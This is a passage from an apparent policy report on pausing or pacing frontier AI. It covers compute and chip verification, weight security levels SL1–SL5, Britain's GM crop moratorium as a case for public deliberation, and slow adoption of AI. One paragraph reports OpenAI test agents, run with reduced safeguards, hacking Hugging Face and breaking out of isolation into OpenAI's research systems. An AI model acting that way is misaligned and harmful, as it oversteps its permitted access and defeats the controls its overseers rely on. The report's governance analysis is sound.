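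The order makes sense because the first stage is technically easier and would be enough to support a pause on training. It would not be enough for the pacing Amodei wants, in which companies keep training under supervision, which is why Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into verifying inference. Inference may also stop being safe. A model that can do AI research makes progress on it while running, so a monitor that only confirmed the model was running, and not being trained, would not detect that research.

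Some critics of Plan A object to any chip tracking, calling it a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison and explains that the purpose is a deal on which neither country could cheat. The objection is weak against a rule like the draft treaty's, since few private citizens own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. It would be stronger if better methods made much smaller computers dangerous. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor people's home computers, which is one reason they want to restrict research.

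### What gets harder with time

Barnett examined fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rated how easily anyone could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI that need far less compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can operate without people |
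| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak enforcement |

The obstacles in the first row are all technical, and most of the political ones are in the middle and last rows. A government that refuses inspectors this year may admit them after a frightening incident. But researchers cannot forget a more efficient algorithm, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive.

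Algorithmic progress may set the tightest limit. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The draft treaty lets people keep 16 chips unmonitored. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, its compute requirement would have to fall by a factor of 6,250 before 16 chips could complete it in the same time. That would take about eight years at the slowest rate and a little over two at the fastest. Plan A's ten-year window is longer than either, so the plan seems to depend on controlling research progress as well as counting chips.

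These ratings are judgements, and Barnett admits there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, which is reasonable if the early steps impose little burden, as is true of several of his. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing monitoring equipment, sharing information with rival governments, and requiring AI companies to report their models' capabilities. He also suggests resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. None of these measures would stop anyone from training a model. Barnett says less about what might get easier with time, such as using AI to search a company's records for violations.

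A slowdown would only partly preserve the opportunity to verify limits on AI development. A limit on training runs would not stop manufacturers from selling chips to hundreds of new buyers, or smugglers from moving them. It also would not stop people from publishing more efficient methods, unless it covered research too. A slowdown meant to give people time to build verification would therefore have to include chip tracking from the start, or that work could get harder during the slowdown.

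### Starting without finished tools

A lasting slowdown needs verification, because each side will otherwise suspect the other of cheating, but verification is one of the things a slowdown is supposed to give people time to build. This is circular, but not every slowdown needs the same degree of certainty. A first step can rely on cruder checks than a later one, and people have suggested several places to begin.

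The crudest check is to turn the chips off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once better tools were available, so AI companies would have a strong reason to pay for them, like the drilling companies that could not get permits without containment equipment. But nobody could use the AI systems in the meantime, and Barnett regards a shutdown as a last resort. Few governments would agree to one without a disaster, and most would be under pressure to end it before the tools were ready.

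Companies could start with their own operations, which would be far less disruptive. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that they regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips, including waiting periods, needs these audited reports, because a company could otherwise break the rules using compute that nobody was monitoring.

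In the procedure Larsen and Dean describe, a company logs every job, with the person responsible, the type of chip and the hours used. It then sorts the jobs by whether they could make AI more capable, adds an estimate of idle time, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor examines the result. Larsen and Dean think the basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported using 20% on capability, as in their example of a disclosure under pacing, might really be using 26%. That is accurate enough to show whether a company has made a large change, but probably not to settle a dispute between governments.

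Starting domestically would also teach auditors how AI companies use their chips before anyone had to write a treaty. But it would not reassure the United States and China about each other. Scher and colleagues therefore propose their own sequence, which begins with international transparency and confidence-building and works up to the full agreement. Daley considers a similar intermediate step, in which the two countries would declare and monitor large training runs without limiting their number. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, and a failure of verification would do less harm than it would under a ban.

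The engineering can go ahead without a slowdown, and this does the most to break the circle. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear verification to argue that technical work should start even when an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts on verification. IFP recommends that the United States use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A group of such experts could do for AI roughly what seismologists did for the test ban during their eighteen years of preparation, although it would have to work much faster.

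The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a one-day meeting in May of over 100 researchers and engineers working on sensors, cryptographic proofs and related methods. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described "a small group of engineers" building the technology. The seismologists of 1959 had the support of a Defense Department programme within months of the first serious dispute over detection. The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing has no comparable programme, and neither government has announced a date by which the equipment should work.

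## Securing model weights

Monitors enforcing an agreement could catch every secret training run and still miss a government that stole a finished model, because the thief would not have to train anything. Running the stolen model might not take many chips either. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves unmonitored have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold one copy of a model with a terabyte of weights. One copy would be far too slow to replace a company's research department, but it could help a small group plan a cyberattack.

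Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of using the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent for having it produce about 750 words. A thief can also remove safeguards. Lahav and Nevo, who both worked on the RAND study, write in *The AI Security Landscape* that removing many of a model's safeguards is fairly straightforward for anyone with access to the system.

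Suppose a company finishes a model and, under a waiting period, waits 60 days before using it to help build the next one. A rival that steals the weights on the first day can start using them to build its own next model right away, so the waiting period delays the company but not the rival.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was already worried about the theft of model weights in 2023. He favoured a worldwide pause in principle, and thought strong enough information security could take years to build. He also pointed out that a stolen model can become more dangerous later, as people find ways to improve it without training a new one. A company that discovers such a danger can withdraw its own model but not a stolen copy.

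### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers each level should usually stop.

| Level | Meant to stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern software, multifactor login, records of access |
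| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Good industry practice throughout, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

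Attackers at SL5, the last level, have far more resources than those at SL4. The AI Futures Project's *Security Forecast* describes SL4 attackers as teams of about 100 people with up to $10 million and a year to work, and SL5 attackers as teams of about 1,000 people with up to $1 billion and several years. States carry out more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year.

A company cannot make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. Excellent software security does not help if a spy can bribe an engineer or walk into the building. The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Finishing the work on SL5 would therefore not settle whether the weights were safe.

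In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5, the highest security level, was not yet possible. In March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) set out a first draft of detailed requirements for it. In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* added five parallel levels for protecting research methods and listed 44 ways to steal them. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass one on in a short conversation.

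### How secure the developers are

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. The most advanced might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. This was an informal judgement based on working with the companies, which had not published their levels. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, also put them at SL2 or SL3, according to its summary.

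The companies' published commitments in 2025 did not go much further. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Anthropic promised more, but its standard for one class of models did not cover insiders who could request access to systems that handle the weights. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critique by an outside observer, argues that this exception probably applies to many employees. An outsider who takes over such an employee's account has the same access, so in practice the standard also fails to cover many outside attackers. Anthropic's next standard was supposed to stop theft by states, but the company had not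 yet specified it.

There are some signs of change in 2026. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) says Nevo's work on weights set a standard that many frontier developers now use. However, RAND employs Nevo, and a company can use the standard whatever security level it has reached. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the SL5 draft, which aims to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. This suggests that neither company has reached it yet.

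OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This accident is the clearest recent evidence about a developer's internal security. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their safeguards, and breaking into research systems is not the same as taking the weights. But the controls meant to isolate the agents failed against an attacker that was already inside, which is the kind of attacker SL3 is supposed to stop.

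### What the highest level would involve

Under the draft standard, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be in smaller enclaves inside that network. Only digitally signed code that had passed tests could run there, so researchers could not run improvised experiments. Each enclave's connection would physically limit how much data could leave, and anything larger would have to be moved on encrypted drives.

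A connection limited to 100,000 bits a second can still carry about 2,000 words of text every second, but a thief using all of it would need about two and a half years to copy a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) of weights. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously hamper legitimate work.

The limit also makes training much harder. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange a lot of data, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may become infeasible. The isolated network is also unsuitable for a product that millions of people use over the internet, and RAND thought that protecting such a product at SL5 would take more research. This matters less for an unreleased model in a waiting period.

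### How long each part takes

Estimates of the total time range from about two to five years. In the talk, the former Anthropic employee suggested perhaps five years of research and development. Nevo proposed a national programme lasting two to three. The task force behind the draft standard started in March 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029, which gives it three to four years. Its goal is to have everything ready so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

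Software and access rules are the quickest part. A company can move all copies of its weights to a few servers and cut the number of people with access within months, if managers tolerate the complaints. Making the software itself trustworthy takes much longer, since a leading developer may depend on up to billions of lines of code. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that replacing outside software with a company's own tools can backfire. New internal tools haven't had as many people finding their flaws as widely used programs have.

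Vetting staff depends on law as well as money. The draft standard sorts employees into five tiers, with checks ranging from basic background searches to interviews with the person and their references. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a leading intelligence service, or whether it would need government help. Thiergart said in 2025 that government clearances are too slow for the industry and that many of its engineers are not American citizens. Replacing those engineers would mean losing people the companies depend on. Nevo notes that nuclear regulators already have special legal powers to screen workers. Congress could create similar powers for AI, but passing a law would take time.

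SL5 requires chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical possession of the chip. Some current AI chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and their makers do not promise that the chips will resist physical attacks. Chip makers have to build in the missing protections, which take years to develop, so an AI company has to request them while the chip is still being designed.

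Purpose-built data centres cost the most. The rooms need continuous walls, shielding against stray radio signals, filtered power and double doors that let people through one at a time, and builders can't easily add all this later. Nevo recommends a feasibility study, then a small prototype that runs models without training them, and finally full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the full-scale sites, and companies would help run them.

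The entries below are rough estimates, and assume that nobody starts until the slowdown does.

| Work | Main limits | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and access rules | Engineers, staff tolerance | Most of SL3 | Much of SL4 | SL5, if the methods work |
| Staff vetting | Law, trained investigators | Stricter company checks | A full private system | Vetting with government help |
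| New hardware | Chip design and production | A list of requirements | Designs and test chips | Chips in wide use |
| Data centres | Money, sites, construction | A feasibility study | A small prototype | The first full-scale sites |

Six months is also the time the task force allows for switching to SL5 once everything is ready. A short slowdown could therefore be very useful after several years of preparation, but would achieve little at this level without that preparation.

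SL5 may not be ready in time. The draft standard is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating its research, and Lifland and colleagues expect full automation in 2027. If the preparations finish at the end of 2028 and the switch takes another six months, SL5 would be in place in mid-2029. Even if automation came only at the end of 2027, a slowdown would have to delay it by eighteen months, six months longer than the year that Larsen and Dean estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also describes SL5 as likely to arrive after automated AI research.

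*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, finds that important defences against attacks by states are underfunded and proposes government research programmes to develop them. Nevo argues that creating the tools would not in itself slow anyone down.

### The cost in research speed

Using security tools slows researchers down. The Apollo Research essay describes them waiting for approval to run experiments, seeing fewer of their colleagues' results and losing the help of the newest models. Nevo thinks the market will not produce enough security, for two reasons. A company that accepted these constraints alone would fall behind its competitors, and companies suffer only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages a model.

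A slowdown that applied to every leading developer would remove much of the competitive penalty for strengthening security. Under a limit on research compute like Larsen and Dean's, delays to capability research would matter less, and some engineers could move to security. Security requirements could also provide part of the slowdown.

Strict security would also slow alignment research, perhaps more than it slows AI development. Much of that research consists of testing the most capable models in many ways, and strict security limits who may run the tests and what data they may take away. If every experiment took one and a half times as long, a two-year slowdown would yield only sixteen months' worth of alignment experiments. The essay still describes this as a small sacrifice for protecting a technology that could do extreme harm. But an advocate of a slowdown cannot count the same two years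 in full for both security and alignment research.

### More time for the thief

Attackers would also use the time. When a new model replaces the old one every few months, a thief who takes two years to get in steals whatever model the company has by then, and the copy is soon outdated. During a slowdown, a stolen copy stays near the frontier for much longer. If the bandwidth limit makes a leak take two and a half years, the leak is nearly worthless when the model is obsolete after one year, but very valuable when the model is still among the best.

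Suppose a state has a 10% chance of stealing a company's best model in any given year. The chance of at least one theft over five years is then 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, with or without a slowdown, because the company always has a best model to steal. With a slowdown, the thief gets a less capable model, which matters most if the fear is of a catastrophe caused by the model. But the stolen model is also closer to the best that anyone has, and people who fear a rival taking the lead will care most about that.

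Improving security during the slowdown lowers the total risk. If the annual chance fell to 2% after the first two years, the five-year figure would be 24%. Most of the remaining risk comes from those first two years, so a government would do well to demand the quick SL3 measures at the start instead of waiting for the complete system. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are disputed. According to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, people disagree about whether a company can keep a determined state out at all, and for how long.

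A slowdown could strengthen or weaken the commercial motive to secure model weights. A model that earns money for three years is more worth protecting than one that earns it for six months. But if rivals catch up in the meantime, a company has less of a lead to protect, and investors may be less willing to pay for security that brings in no customers. Companies might also build fewer data centres, and new buildings are the best opportunity to include shielding and secure chips.

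A government could avoid depending on this motive by making security a condition of training or running a frontier model, as the Interior Department did with containment equipment for oil wells. Amodei wants the law to require strong protection of weights, regular attempts by testers to break in, and cooperation with the government against major attackers. OpenAI also wants governments to require developers to secure their systems. Neither proposal requires a slowdown, although a slowdown would make a strict deadline easier for companies to meet.

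### Keeping secrets and letting inspectors in

The more tightly a company protects its models, the harder it is for anyone to check what the company is doing with them. In an SL5 facility, only staff with the highest internal clearance could move around unescorted, and always in pairs. Everyone else, including suppliers, would need a constant escort, and the company would log what they did. Inspectors from a rival country could visit on those terms, but they could hardly have the free access to code and messages that whole-lab inspection requires. RAND lists access that the company has approved among the ways to steal weights.

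Some monitoring equipment has the same problem. Kimpson's method detects hidden training from the current supplied to a chip, but the draft standard requires filtered power so that nobody outside can learn anything from the electricity supply. Both could work if the sensor were inside the shielded room and sent out only a short answer, such as whether the chips had done any training that hour. The two governments would then have to agree on who built the sensor, since someone could hide spying equipment in it.

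Other equipment could serve both purposes. An SL5 chip should be able to prove cryptographically, to someone far away, which chip it is and what software it is set up to run. A company needs this proof to know that nobody has tampered with its hardware. An inspector could use it to check that a chip was running an approved program, though a Chinese inspector might not trust a proof from an American chip.

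Plan A resolves much of the conflict by giving up secrecy about research. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a system in which, roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment any researcher can run. The disadvantage is that a hidden project would get the best methods without having to develop them, and would need only chips and staff.

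The weights would still need protection, or a country could copy a model and run it outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project has separate supplements to Plan A on security and on transparency, and the two aims are hard to reconcile here. A controlled interface, already part of RAND's SL3, lets people experiment on a model without being able to copy it. But the Apollo Research essay warns that wide access to the latest models greatly increases the risk of theft, and Plan A would give access to far more people than work at any one company. In the scenario, dozens of companies around the world also catch up with the frontier. This would give governments with such a company of their own less reason to steal a model, but it would also give terrorist groups dozens of places to steal one from.

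## Britain's GM crop moratorium and public deliberation on AI

Verification and security are mostly jobs for engineers and officials. Amodei also wants extra time so that the public can deliberate about AI. Britain gave its public a chance to deliberate about genetically modified (GM) crops. It grew none commercially from 1998 to 2004, while researchers ran large field trials and the government paid for a science review, a study of costs and benefits, and a national debate. Ministers' final decision closely followed the trial results. About 20,000 people attended meetings for the debate, but it had little visible effect on the decision.

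### The field trials

In the late 1990s seed companies wanted to sell British farmers beet, maize and oilseed rape that could survive powerful herbicides. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried about the effect on farmland wildlife. Farmers growing these crops could spray late in the season and kill weeds that ordinary herbicides missed, and many insects depend on those weeds. In 1998 the government agreed to test the effect. The Ecologist's *Debate, What Debate?* reports that the companies voluntarily agreed not to commercialise the crops until the results were known.

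Squire, one of the scientists, recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that his group began work in April 1999 and spent the first year on the design. They calculated that they would need 60 to 75 fields of each crop to detect an effect above the variation caused by weather and ordinary farming. They split each field in two, and the farmer managed a conventional crop in the usual way on one half and grew the GM crop on the other with the herbicide its maker recommended. Because both halves had the same weather and much the same soil, most of the difference between them came from the crop and its spraying. The trials covered 266 fields in the end, according to *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reused the data.

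The scientists published results for the three spring-sown crops in October 2003. GMWatch's *GM crops harmful to wildlife / Farm Scale Evaluations published* (2003) reprints the press release, which gives the main differences.

| Crop | Weeds in the GM half | Insects in the GM half | Government's decision in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | A third to a sixth of the conventional weight by the end of the season | Fewer bees and butterflies | Oppose |
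| Spring oilseed rape | A third to a sixth of the conventional weight by the end of the season | Fewer butterflies | Oppose |
| Maize | 82% more by weight | More of several kinds | Allow, with conditions |

GM maize did better because the usual herbicides for maize were so effective that they left insects even less to eat. But the European Union was phasing out one of the main ones, atrazine, so the researchers had compared GM maize with a practice that was about to end. A parliamentary committee objected to this. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, replied that independent scientists had reassessed the maize results and found them still valid. Squire was more cautious, and wrote that further study was needed to know whether the result would hold without the old herbicides.

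The five years between the decision and the results were well spent. GeneWatch, a group critical of GM crops, pointed out that the government's advisers had cleared the GM oilseed rape in 1997 and that Britain had agreed to let companies market it. Other European countries blocked the marketing. Without that opposition, farmers might have been growing the crop for years before anyone measured its effect on wildlife.

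The moratorium also let the researchers plant GM crops. A ban on all planting would have left them with nothing to measure.

### The national debate

In September 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which advised the government on the social side of GM farming, argued that the trials should not be the only basis for a decision and recommended a public debate. Ministers agreed in 2002 and offered £250,000. Hagan reported in *UK extends GM crops debate deadline* that the advisers helping to set up the debate called this "derisory". They eventually got £500,000, and the deadline moved from June to September 2003. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, later told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate".

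*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how Britain's "GM Nation?" debate worked. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, mostly members of the public with no previous involvement, to find out which questions mattered to them. The debate ran for six weeks from June 2003. Six national meetings attracted about 1,000 people. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 more meetings, and voluntary groups held over 600. People also returned 36,553 feedback forms. The budget came to about £25 for each person who attended a meeting.

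Anyone could attend, so the organisers expected committed people to be over-represented. As a check, they recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched GM themselves and kept diaries of what they read and discussed. They answered the same 13 questions at both meetings.

### Who took part and how their views moved

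The official evaluators also commissioned a national survey, MORI's *GM Food*, which began the day after the debate ended. The three sources had different findings on public opinion.

| | Volunteers | Narrow-but-deep groups | National survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 36,553 forms | 77 people | 1,363 people |
| Main view | Just over half never wanted GM crops in Britain | Uncertain, and in favour of delay and more tests | 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither |

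McCarthy reported that the industry's trade body claimed campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected this, but the volunteers were clearly unusual. *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2008) drew on 620 questionnaires collected at the national meetings and found that two-thirds of respondents had degrees, compared with a fifth of British adults.

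The organisers concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they learned more, but their summary, reprinted in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003), is more mixed. After two weeks, members of the narrow-but-deep groups were more concerned about the risks of GM but also more willing to accept that it might bring medical benefits and help developing countries. They had chosen their own reading, much of it from interested parties, so the design could not separate the effect of learning about GM from that of reading one side's material. The groups' 77 members were also too few to represent the country.

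Nationally, however, opposition to GM food fell in MORI's surveys from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate. Support barely changed, at 13–14%, and most of the shift was towards having no firm opinion. The debate may not have caused this, since most people took no part in it, but there is no sign that it turned the country further against GM.

There is little evidence of what people learned. The feedback forms collected opinions but did not test knowledge. Many participants judged the meetings by whether they had learned something, yet half of those at the national meetings felt they had not received all the information they wanted. The organisers handed out booklets of arguments for and against GM but left no time to read them. In the national survey, only 19% felt well informed about GM food.

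Participants liked how the organisers ran the meetings but doubted that the meetings would affect policy. In the evaluators' questionnaires, 78% agreed they had been able to have their say. But 80% thought the event came too late to influence policy, and 72% did not expect the government to take it seriously.

More time would have fixed only some of these flaws. *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, the evaluators' main paper, attributes them partly to the schedule, the budget and political pressure, but also to a lack of expertise in designing such events. The evaluators received the organisers' list of aims only after the first workshop. They worked unpaid because the budget did not cover them.

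### The decision of 2004

Beckett announced the government's policy on 9 March 2004. As Hansard (2004) records, she acknowledged that the debate had found general unease and little support for growing GM crops soon. She then opposed the beet and oilseed rape, which had done badly in the trials, and approved the maize in principle. When an opposition spokesman asked what the debate had been for, she replied that the commission had meant it to explore people's concerns and questions and had never intended a referendum.

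Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence, because policy followed other concerns and the debate's results had no clear input. Beckett did say that the public wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labels, and she promised rules to protect neighbouring farms. But she took the proposed code of practice for farmers from the commission's advice, and her statement would have been much the same without the debate.

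Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, decided not to go ahead. It complained about the constraints the government had placed on its approval, according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*. The people who had asked for a delay got one, though apparently because of a company's commercial decision. Five years later Britain still had no commercial GM crops. The commission responsible for public deliberation, which had proposed the debate, had closed in 2005.

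### What the European Union built

The European Union had a parallel, informal moratorium. From 1998, enough governments refused to approve new GM products that approvals stopped, and several of them wanted better rules first. A 2001 directive set principles for assessing environmental risk and required companies to monitor products after approval, according to SeedQuest. Two regulations followed, one on GM food and feed and one on labelling and tracing GM products, and applied from 18 April 2004, according to Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU*. The first new approval, for a sweet corn, came the next month, according to the USDA Foreign Agricultural Service.

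The halt worked as a way of getting rules written, and it ended only weeks after they took effect. But the rules mainly dealt with safety and consumer choice, and many governments still did not want GM crops grown in their countries. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) let each member country restrict or prohibit growing them. By October 2015, 15 of the 28 members had said they would opt out, according to Greens/EFA's *Majority of EU member states opt to ban GMO cultivation* (2015).

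An Italian farmer who planted GM maize despite a national ban had to destroy it and faced fines of €50,000, Eunews (2026) reports. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) upheld the procedure behind the ban. It held that a country needs to justify such a ban only if the company holding the authorisation objects. By then the dispute over GM crops had lasted almost 28 years. Letting each country decide for itself reduced the dispute without settling who was right. This works for crops, because one country can ban them while its neighbour grows them, but it does not work for dangerous AI.

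### Asking the public about AI

Organisers of public discussions on AI have avoided some of Britain's mistakes. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses deliberative polls, in which a broadly representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. The organisers choose the participants and can measure how their views change.

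Stanford and Meta held a deliberative forum on AI in October 2023 and published the results the following April. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, discussed how chatbots should behave. Most would let a chatbot use earlier conversations or seem humanlike, provided that users knew about it. Participants appear to have ended slightly more favourable to AI than they began. In late 2025, about 500 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a similar forum, with several technology companies involved. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 people selected by lot, who met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for the country's presidency of the EU Council, but their opinions were not measured before and after.

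The Stanford forums covered how companies should design their products and gave participants no way to say that a company should wait before building a more capable model. The forums show that ordinary people can discuss AI in some detail, but they are poor evidence of what an informed public would think about a slowdown.

Pollsters have asked about this more directly, usually without giving people any information first. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, published a poll in which 64% thought superhuman AI should be developed only once it was proven safe and controllable, or never. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, so opinion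 may have changed since.

These answers show that many people would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. They do not show support for any particular pause, and they reveal little about how much people know. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 47% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI, which doesn't require knowing much about it. Someone can reasonably want caution because they know little, as many people did with GM food. But that opinion could change once people learn what a slowdown would involve, and a government that relied on it might lose public support when the drawbacks appeared.

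### The argument from legitimacy

The case for asking the public about AI rests on who bears the risk, and it holds even if the public is not good at judging AI. If a company builds a system that could kill or impoverish people with no connection to the company, those people have a claim to a say beforehand. Nobody can ask each of them for permission, so the decision has to be collective. That decision means little unless people have time to understand what they are choosing and to make the choice while they can still refuse. If development moves too fast for that, the company takes the risk on everyone's behalf without authorisation.

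Another reason, according to Rowe and colleagues, is that when the science is uncertain, experts' decisions depend partly on their values, which are no more inherently valid than anyone else's. An engineer may know more than a bus driver about how likely a model is to escape control, but has no special authority on how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress.

This argument supports a slowdown only until the public has decided. If people deliberated and chose to go ahead quickly, the argument would give no reason to wait longer. Anyone who wants a slowdown whatever the public decides needs a different argument, such as one based on safety.

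Another objection is that elected governments already make these decisions. Voters choose representatives so that they do not have to study every technology, and Beckett had the authority to approve a crop that most people did not want. This is a good objection where a government has decided, but it is weaker for frontier AI, where companies mostly choose for themselves when to train a more capable model. A government elected in one country also cannot authorise a risk to people elsewhere. Even when the British government did decide, in 2004, the Liberal Democrat spokesman complained that ministers had made a probably irreversible decision without first giving Parliament a debate and a vote.

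Governments and companies can also hold a deliberation for show or ignore its results. Many participants in the GM debate expected ministers to ignore them, and were largely right. The AI companies that would have to slow down have helped sponsor some of the discussions about AI, and a sponsor can influence which questions participants are asked. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should set the pace, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for pacing, and expects the company to revise its proposals if they get in its way. A public body with its own budget could run a more credible process, but the government would still need to promise to respond to the results by a fixed date, since nobody had to explain in 2004 why the GM debate had changed so little.

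The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. A slowdown also imposes a delay on people who never agreed to it, including patients who might die waiting for a treatment. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Britain lost little by delaying GM crops, since the government's economic study found that the available ones offered British farmers only small benefits. It could lose far more by delaying AI. The usual answer is that people can still enjoy a late benefit but could not undo a catastrophe. This is true of society as a whole but not of a patient who dies waiting, so an honest deliberation would have to consider the harm caused by delay.

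Debate might also polarise people. The GM evidence is too thin to show whether it does. Attitudes in the small groups hardened on some points and softened on others, while opposition fell nationally. How organisers recruit people probably matters, because open meetings attract those who have already taken a side, while a random sample includes many who have not. The Cambridge residents who reviewed recombinant DNA research in 1976 came from neither side, and a divided council accepted their conclusions unanimously.

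How long such a process takes depends mostly on preparation. Two years passed between the British commission's recommendation and the final report, but the public meetings took only six weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could accommodate the meetings but would leave very little time to recruit people, write balanced material or agree on a question. A year might be enough for all of it if someone already had the money and the task. The three steps in Amodei's plan cover outside evaluators, coordination among democratic countries and coordination with the rest of the world. None of them makes anyone responsible for organising the public deliberation he hopes for. A government could assign that job now, while development continues, so that people are ready to discuss a slowdown before it begins.

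## Adapting to AI systems already in use

The public can deliberate about AI before companies build it, but people mostly adjust afterwards, as they find out how a system affects their work. If better AI came later, they would have more time to adjust to the systems they already have. How much this would help depends on why they have been slow to adjust so far.

### How far use lags behind capability

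Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the payments company Stripe tried it on a program with 50 million lines of code. According to Anthropic, the model took a day to make a program-wide change that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

Few organisations get anything like this from AI. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

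The surveys measure different things. The Census Bureau counts businesses, most of which are small, while Gallup's 53% includes people who only ask a chatbot to tidy up an email every few months. But none of the surveys suggests that most employers have reorganised their work around AI.

### Why organisations are slow

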